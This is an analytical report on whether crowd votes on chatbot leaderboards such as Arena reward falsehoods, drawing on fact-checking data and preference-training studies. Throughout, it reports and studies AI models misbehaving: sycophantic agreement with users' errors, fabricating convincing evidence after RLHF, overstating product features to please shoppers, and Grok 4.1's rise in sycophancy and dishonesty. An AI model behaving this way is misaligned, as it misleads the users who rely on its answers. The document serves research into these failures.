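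The nearest figures come from a much smaller study of people outside Arena. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two instances the user had picked the option with the most mistakes, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate. Some people do check facts, at least on subjects they know. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

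### Checking the checkers

Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. *NewsBench* gives this some support, since its senior fact-checkers often sided with an AI judge against the first human verdict or found the claim ambiguous. But Arena has not published its own checkers' error rate, and calibration is no substitute for it. If 87% of the claims in the text battles were true, a checker that gave every claim an 87% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which of two answers was more accurate.

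With an error rate, readers could also judge how often a "false" label is wrong. Suppose the checkers wrongly reject 5% of true claims and wrongly accept 20% of false ones. If they reported that 87% of claims were true, the actual share would be about 89%, but about a third of the claims they marked false would be true. Arena calls its checking "very pedantic", so mistaken rejections are a real possibility.

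From February 2026 the British charity Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to write on, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. One Gemini model said King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and cited fake news articles as evidence, which shows how web search can make a false claim look well supported. Full Fact's count doesn't give an error rate for Arena's checkers, because the charity chose claims that were already misleading people, many of them about new images and breaking news. Arena's checkers also differ in that they work in groups and judge text.

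Common misconceptions pose a similar problem. The checkers should judge the Great Wall myth correctly, because credible sites have debunked it many times. They are more likely to fail on a false figure that credible sites repeat. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes chatbots giving "zombie statistics", some of which appeared in reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica. A checker that relies on those sources would pass the popular figure and might reject the correct one. Chatbots, voters and checkers would then all make the same mistake, and checking more claims would not expose it.

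The checkers could also favour some companies' models. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. The bias may be much smaller in fact-checking, because deciding whether a claim matches a web page leaves less room for preference than choosing a favourite answer. But Arena hasn't named the checking models, so outsiders can't tell whether any company's model checked its own answers.

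This matters more because OpenAI, Google and xAI use Arena's evaluation service. OpenAI's and xAI's models do well on factuality and Google's do less well, so the results don't suggest that Arena simply favors its customers. Outsiders still have to take the labels largely on trust, because Arena's announcement includes only a sample of the claims. If Arena published all the labels, with the web pages behind each verdict, other researchers could check them.

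Even perfect checkers would miss some falsehoods, because the factuality ranking leaves out claims that no web page can confirm or refute. Arena gives the example of a chatbot that claims to have run all the tests on a program when it has run none. The ranking also can't penalise an answer that misleads by omission if every claim in it is true.

### Comparisons with other tests

Independent tests don't all agree with Arena's checkers about which companies' models are the most factual. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs an index that rewards correct answers, deducts for wrong ones and makes no deduction when a model declines to answer. It runs from −100 to 100. The scores below come from Expansión's *ChatGPT, Claude o Gemini* (2026), published in March, and the Arena ranks of 8 April from MUFG's *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026):

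| Model | Arena rank by votes | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 | 33 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 |

The two orders are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Random orders would agree at least this well about 7% of the time, and the models' versions and settings don't match exactly, so the agreement is weak evidence that votes track factual reliability. OpenAI's result is more informative, because GPT-5.4 scored lowest of the five even though Arena found OpenAI's newest models generally more factual than Anthropic's. Arena's use of newer models may partly explain this difference, but the tests also measure different things. A model that rarely makes false statements in everyday conversations can still guess too often on questions it can't answer.

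*DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test of systems that research a question and write up the results, put Perplexity's Sonar ahead of Claude Opus, whereas human voters preferred Claude. The paper attributes this to its AI examiner strictly penalizing invented details, while crowds reward fluent, well-presented answers. That interpretation is plausible, but it comes from reading the battle logs and still needs to be checked with a count.

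The comparison most relevant to misconceptions comes from Giskard, a company that sells tests of AI systems. Its benchmark, Phare, has funding from Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) describe separate tests for recalling facts, rejecting false claims that the user asks about, and noticing a false premise in a question. Three AI judges compare each answer with reference material and decide by majority. The questions are in English, French or Spanish. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins an election. The story is false, but one example answer describes a secret agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister.

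In April 2025, Dora reported for Giskard in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that the models ranked highest on Arena were not necessarily the most resistant to such fabrications, but he gave no correlation. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), published that December, is more favourable to the voters. It calls the Arena score a "strong predictor" of accuracy on factual questions, though it found almost no link between the score and how well models handle false premises.

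Differences in method may explain why Phare found a stronger link than Arena's "weak positive correlation". Phare included older and weaker models, and a wide range of ability makes any correlation look stronger. It also asked every model the same questions, while Arena checked whatever claims each model made.

Phare's experiments also suggest that length, which voters are criticized for rewarding, can help accuracy. When Le Jeune and colleagues told models to answer briefly, 11 of 17 became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Dora's explanation is that a good rebuttal takes space. A true answer about the Great Wall, for example, may need an extra paragraph.

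Giskard suggests that sycophancy may explain why it found no clear relationship between a model's Arena rank and how well it challenges false premises, since voters may prefer models that don't contradict them. In the original tests, users who stated a false claim confidently got fewer corrections, by up to 15%, and the effect was significant in ten of the 17 models. But the tests measured how models respond to confident users, not how those users would have voted. If voters consistently punished corrections, models that challenge false premises might be expected to rank lower on Arena, all else being equal, yet Giskard found no clear relationship in either direction. Another possible explanation is that Arena's users seldom ask questions with false premises, in which case a model's skill at spotting them would rarely affect a vote.

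## What models learn to assert when they are trained on votes

Voters can reward at least four kinds of falsehood, and a false premise in the user's question leads to only one of them:

| Falsehood | Example | Why a voter may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| A misconception the voter holds | The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | It matches what the voter already believes |
| A fabrication the voter can't check | An invented death toll for a battle in the Thirty Years' War | It is specific and looks like research |
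| Agreement with a false premise | A user asks why the war ended in 1658, and the answer gives reasons | It doesn't contradict the user |
| Overstatement | A drug that helped some patients in one trial "cures" the disease | It is better news than the truth |

The categories overlap. For example, someone who asks why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is using a misconception as a premise. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. A search engine would expose most misconceptions and many fabrications, but it helps less with overstatement, where every detail may be true but the claim is too strong. Most of the evidence on all four categories comes from people other than Arena's voters.

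### How voters who know the answer can lose

In a hypothetical vote between a true and a false answer, 20 of 100 voters know the truth, 10 believe the false answer and 70 don't know which is right. The false answer is more polished, so 60% of those who don't know, or 42 people, choose it. Together with the 10 who believe it, they give it a 52 to 48 win, although twice as many voters know the truth as believe the falsehood.

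Let *k* be the share of voters who know the truth, *m* the share who hold the misconception, *u* the share who don't know, and *q* the proportion of that last group who pick the false answer. The false answer's lead over an even split is then:

$$F - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{m-k}{2} + u\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

In the example, the voters with an opinion lower the false answer's share by five points, and its polish raises it by seven. If the two answers were equally polished, *q* would be one half, the second term would be zero and the false answer would get only 45%. A slightly better-informed crowd would also favor the true answer. If some of the 70 learned it, it would win once just over 23% of voters knew it.

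The result therefore depends on how many voters know the subject. If Arena's voters are mainly hobbyists and researchers, as its founders expected, they might divide as follows (these shares are invented too, and *q* is still 60%):

| Subject | Know the truth | Hold the misconception | Don't know | Votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50% | 5% | 45% | 32% |
| Medicine | 15% | 15% | 70% | 57% |
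| Law | 10% | 10% | 80% | 58% |

Arena's voters should therefore reject errors in code more reliably than errors in law or medicine. They can also run code, which should help those who don't know the answer. To test this, specialists would have to find battles in each subject where exactly one answer is right, then count the votes for the wrong one. Arena's fact-check is a poor substitute because it measured the models' accuracy in each subject, not the voters' ability to spot mistakes.

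On a leaderboard, a 52% majority is close to a tie, worth about 14 points even if every battle were like this one. Training can make much more of it. A reward model that reproduced these votes exactly would score the false answer higher by ln(52/48), or 0.08. With the usual penalty for straying from the original chatbot, the ideal end point of RLHF is:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

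Here *r* is the reward for answer *y*, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original chatbot gives each answer half the time. The trained chatbot then gives the false answer 69% of the time if *β* is 0.1, and 98% of the time if *β* is 0.02. Real training may stop well before it reaches these percentages, and a reward model learns from many questions at once. But an answer preferred by a narrow majority of voters can become a chatbot's standard answer.

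### Misconceptions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how people and reward models respond to common false beliefs. The researchers, all at Anthropic, collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, and from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 supplied the rest. In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the researchers compared three kinds of reply:

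- a bare correction, written by a person;
- a correction that also explained why the user was wrong;
- a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, which they selected from 4,096 attempts.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. Adding an explanation to the correction usually raised its score above the falsehood's, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

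The researchers also showed each pair of explained correction and persuasive falsehood to five crowd-workers without internet access. The workers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's false belief, so the experiment shows how often a good argument for a falsehood persuades a bystander. Arena's voters write their own prompts and may be more attached to the belief, but they can also look it up. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

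Sharma and colleagues then used the reward model to select a chatbot's replies or to train the chatbot. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies, the chatbot became less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake. Optimising for a model of people's preferences made answers more truthful in this test. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to flatter their work. The chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

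In another test, they told a chatbot to agree with users and had different judges pick the best of its 4,096 replies. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies picked by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The reward model reduced sycophancy, but much less than the ideal judge did. It dates from 2023 and learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, so these figures are not an estimate for Arena's voters today.

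### Agreement with the user

The same researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, then used those features to predict which reply the paid workers had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

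*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed votes on 12,759 Arena comparisons in which the user had made at least one claim in the conversation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The more agreeable answer won in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, both answers had the same rating. When the ratings differed, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time.

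That is a modest preference, and agreeing is often correct. The researchers, who work at Meta, therefore separated the claims by type and validity. The table shows the lead of the more agreeable answers in percentage points, for Arena and for two sets of judgments from recruited annotators:

| User's claim | Arena | Anthropic's data | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
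| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, such as whether they had treated a friend fairly. The main results give no figure for false factual claims, so they don't show how voters treat a chatbot that corrects a factual error, such as a wrong date for the end of the Thirty Years' War. The preference for agreement was weaker on contested factual claims than on valid ones.

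The difference between Arena and Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, may have to do with who judges. In Arena, the voter is the person the chatbot is agreeing with. But the conversations in the two datasets also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who judges.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified agreement can teach a model to agree when it shouldn't. If most users' claims are valid, agreeable answers win for good reasons, but a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn to reward agreement with both.

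The researchers trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 30,823 prompts from Arena and Anthropic's data, but they used an AI judge with a written rubric instead of voters, so they did not test whether training on votes has this effect. They had searched for values, such as supportiveness, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. One rubric, for social harmony, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The three-point gap is small given that the values were chosen to make it large, and twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

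Giskard did not find a clear link between Arena rank and how models handle false premises. Together with the results above, this makes it unlikely that Arena's votes strongly push models to agree with every factual error. The votes could still have a weaker effect, or one limited to certain subjects.

### Fabrications that readers can't check

The most direct evidence on fabrication comes from an experiment that trained a chatbot with a reward model built from Arena's votes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, long passages with questions that each had one right and one wrong option. The chatbot had to pick an option and argue for it. The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to decide which option was correct. These judges could see the passage, had three minutes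 per question, and earned double pay for a correct verdict.

The team repeated the experiment with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. They also ran a programming version, in which students judged programs and the reward depended on passing two simple tests. In all three, the share of correct answers barely changed, but people approved of the answers more often:

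| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena's votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

To make the last column a fair comparison, the researchers used only questions that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training.

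The chatbot already made up evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the chatbot sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently, and people found its made-up evidence more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. The person judging it agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

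When the researchers trained the chatbot on correctness itself, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read, so three minutes allowed only a search for the relevant part. Arena's voters have no time limit, but they aren't given a passage that contains the answer. The model was small, is now several generations old, and was rewarded only for approval. The results show that a reward model trained on Arena's votes can make wrong answers more convincing, but they don't show how much this happens in a current chatbot.

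The programming results fit the voter-mix prediction only in part. People accepted fewer wrong programs than wrong reading answers, both before and after the model was trained. But training still raised the share of wrong programs they accepted by 18 points, even though they were experienced in Python, had ten minutes per program and could run it.

The training experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* likewise raised a model's win rate but not its test accuracy. Wen and colleagues also report that people became worse at telling when the chatbot was wrong.

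### Overstatement

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied claims made without regard for the truth, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined the word in the title. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who can see only the prices. The chatbot also has a table of features, and the shopper asks for one of them, such as a phone that supports 5G. The researchers varied what the table said about the cheapest product. They then compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded the shopper's immediate satisfaction:

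| What the table said about the feature | Chatbot claimed the product had it, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the chatbot more likely to mention a feature that the product really had, but the chatbot also claimed the feature was there in most of the other cases. When the researchers asked the model the question separately as multiple choice, its estimates still distinguished between the cases. They concluded that its advice had stopped depending on the facts, although the model had not become confused about them. Over 80% of the trained chatbot's replies received the top satisfaction score.

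These figures are extreme, and they come from a setting where overstatement is easy because the shopper can't check anything before giving a rating. On the researchers' broader set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, the same training raised the rates of four misleading habits, such as unverified claims and selective truths, by about eight to ten percentage points. On political questions, the rises were four to ten points.

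The trained models came from an earlier project, which also tested a remedy. Liang (2025), in *RLHS*, showed evaluators a plausible simulation of what would happen next before asking for their feedback. In the shopping case, the evaluator might learn that the phone has no 5G after all. This kept the models better aligned with users' interests than ordinary RLHF did. The models trained with ordinary RLHF also did worse on TruthfulQA and on HaluEval, a test of made-up content, although they had been trained on only one task.

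Most Arena voters vote straight after reading, so like the shopper whose phone hasn't arrived, they don't yet know whether the advice will work. Arena could ask some of them a week later whether it had. Neither project used Arena's votes. The nearest evidence from Arena is Pasch's finding that chatbots lose votes when they disclose what they don't know. A developer would therefore gain votes by leaving the disclosure out, but the finding doesn't show that voters prefer an exaggerated claim to an accurate one.

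### Grok 4.1

These experiments isolate one cause at a time in small models. Grok 4.1, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2025, offers a less controlled test. In the launch announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI said it had used reinforcement learning to optimise "the style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment of the model". Because no program can verify a personality, it used advanced AI models as judges. It also compared preliminary versions with the previous Grok on live traffic for two weeks, and users preferred the new one 64.78% of the time.

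A version of the new model that reasons before answering ranked first on Arena with a score of 1483, and a version that answers directly ranked second with 1465. Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

The evidence on truthfulness is mixed. The announcement reported fewer hallucinations, and the technology site VentureBeat gave the figures. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a safety document published the same day, reported higher rates of dishonesty and sycophancy than for Grok 4. In July 2026 Arena wrote that Grok 4 had been "a solidly factual model" and that the 4.1 series had "heavily regressed", though it gave no number in the text.

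| Measure | Earlier model | Grok 4.1, direct | Grok 4.1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors, using web search | 12.09% (Grok 4 Fast) | 4.22% | |
| FActScore, 500 biography questions (lower is better) | 9.89% (Grok 4 Fast) | 2.97% | |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 43% (Grok 4) | 46% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 7% (Grok 4) | 23% | 19% |
| Arena's factuality finding | Solid (Grok 4) | Much worse (whole series) | Much worse (whole series) |

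Much of the disagreement may come from comparing Grok 4.1 with different earlier models. xAI's hallucination test compared it with Grok 4 Fast, while Arena compared it with Grok 4. If Grok 4 Fast was much less accurate than Grok 4, Grok 4.1 could be more accurate than Grok 4 Fast but less accurate than Grok 4. xAI also sampled requests for information from its own users and gave the model web search, whereas most of the claims Arena checked came from text battles. Search is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, because Arena says the trends among companies' models look similar on its search side.

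The model card's tests measure two other things, dishonesty and sycophancy. For dishonesty, xAI used a benchmark of 1,000 questions that pressures a model to lie, then asks for its answer in a neutral setting and counts contradictions. A model that gives the same wrong date in both settings passes. The rise in the dishonesty rate from 43% to 46% could also be due to chance. The sycophancy test measures how often the model agrees when a user suggests a wrong answer, such as that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. That rate increased by a large amount.

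xAI wrote in the same document that training the model to be less sycophantic had reduced its sycophancy. This can be true even though the rate roughly tripled from Grok 4, if the rest of the new training had raised it further still.

The Grok case doesn't prove that xAI made the model less accurate by tuning it for likeability, though that explanation is plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training chatbots to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. But xAI changed many things at once, including its training against hallucinations, and did not say that it had trained on Arena's votes. In its announcement, it credited AI judges, whose preferences may differ from those of voters. Later Grok models don't show a simple trade-off between accuracy and popularity either. Grok 4.20 was more factual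 than the 4.1 series and still ranked fourth by votes in April 2026, while voters liked the more factual Grok 4.3 far less. A controlled test would train two copies of the same model, one with the personality rewards and one without, and check the claims of both.

### AutoEval: a reward model made from the votes

Arena now has a reward model of its own for evaluating chatbots. On 30 July 2026, according to its changelog, it introduced AutoEval, which ranks new models before people have voted on them. Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes and says that it predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading chatbots do when they act as judges. To score a new chatbot, AutoEval goes through four steps:

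1. It takes real prompts and answers from recent battles.
2. It replaces one of the two answers with the new chatbot's answer to the same prompt.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other.
4. It combines these votes with people's votes on other models to calculate an Arena score.

AutoEval ranks models in less than an hour. Arena tested it by training on votes up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval ordered them correctly over 90% of the time.

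A high correlation shows that AutoEval copies the voters well, so it should also copy errors that many of them share. It could even make some errors worse. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, the more polished answer is false in half of the battles and true in the other half. Voters give it 52% of their votes when it is false and 62% when it is true, because the 20% who know the answer favor the true one. A reward model that can't tell true from false can only learn the average, so it gives the more polished answer 57% every time, even when that answer is false and voters would give it 52%.

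This is a worst case, because a large reward model can recognise many errors. But the test against live votes could easily miss it. If one battle in ten were of this kind, a model that always gave the correct answer in them would lose only about half a percentage point from its win rate, and the ranking would barely change.

Arena presents AutoEval as a measure of preference and suggests using it to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. Arena doesn't mention factuality there, although it had launched its factuality ranking two weeks earlier. A developer who shortlists by AutoEval alone could therefore discard the most accurate candidate before people vote on it or its claims are fact-checked.

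Arena has also shown that its votes are useful for training models, at least for generating images. In October 2026 it reported training image generators on 5 million votes combined with rewards for meeting written criteria, which lifted one of them to second place on its image leaderboard.

### What else shapes a model's answers

Chatbot developers also combine several training signals. xAI lists human feedback, rewards that a program can verify and AI graders among its methods for Grok 4.1, and says it trained the model to be honest. Developers buy judgments from specialists as well. A reward for accuracy can outweigh a narrow preference for a falsehood. In the illustration, the false answer's reward was 0.08 higher, so training would favour the true answer if an accurate fact-checker gave it a bonus of more than 0.08. That is about a seventh of the reward gap equivalent to a 100-point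 lead on Arena. If the checker were right only 80% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed about 0.13.

Rewarding a model for accuracy does little to prevent it from learning voters' errors when the checker shares their misconception or can't find a source. On those questions, the votes may still determine what the model learns.

Chatbots also make errors without being trained on votes. A chatbot can learn the Great Wall myth from its initial training text, and the models that Wen and colleagues studied made up evidence before they had any preference training. The share of a chatbot's false statements that comes from votes is therefore unknown, and even its maker would need to retrain it without the votes to find out.

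None of these studies lists which popular misconceptions Arena's votes reward. Sharma and colleagues chose their 266 misconceptions in advance and tested them on crowd-workers, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted Arena's claims by type and validity rather than by belief. Such a list would require many votes on each misconception. The margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 votes and two points with around 2,400, which is roughly the number needed to distinguish the illustration's 52% from an even split. Few questions are likely to come up that often by chance, so researchers would probably have to recruit voters and give them the questions.
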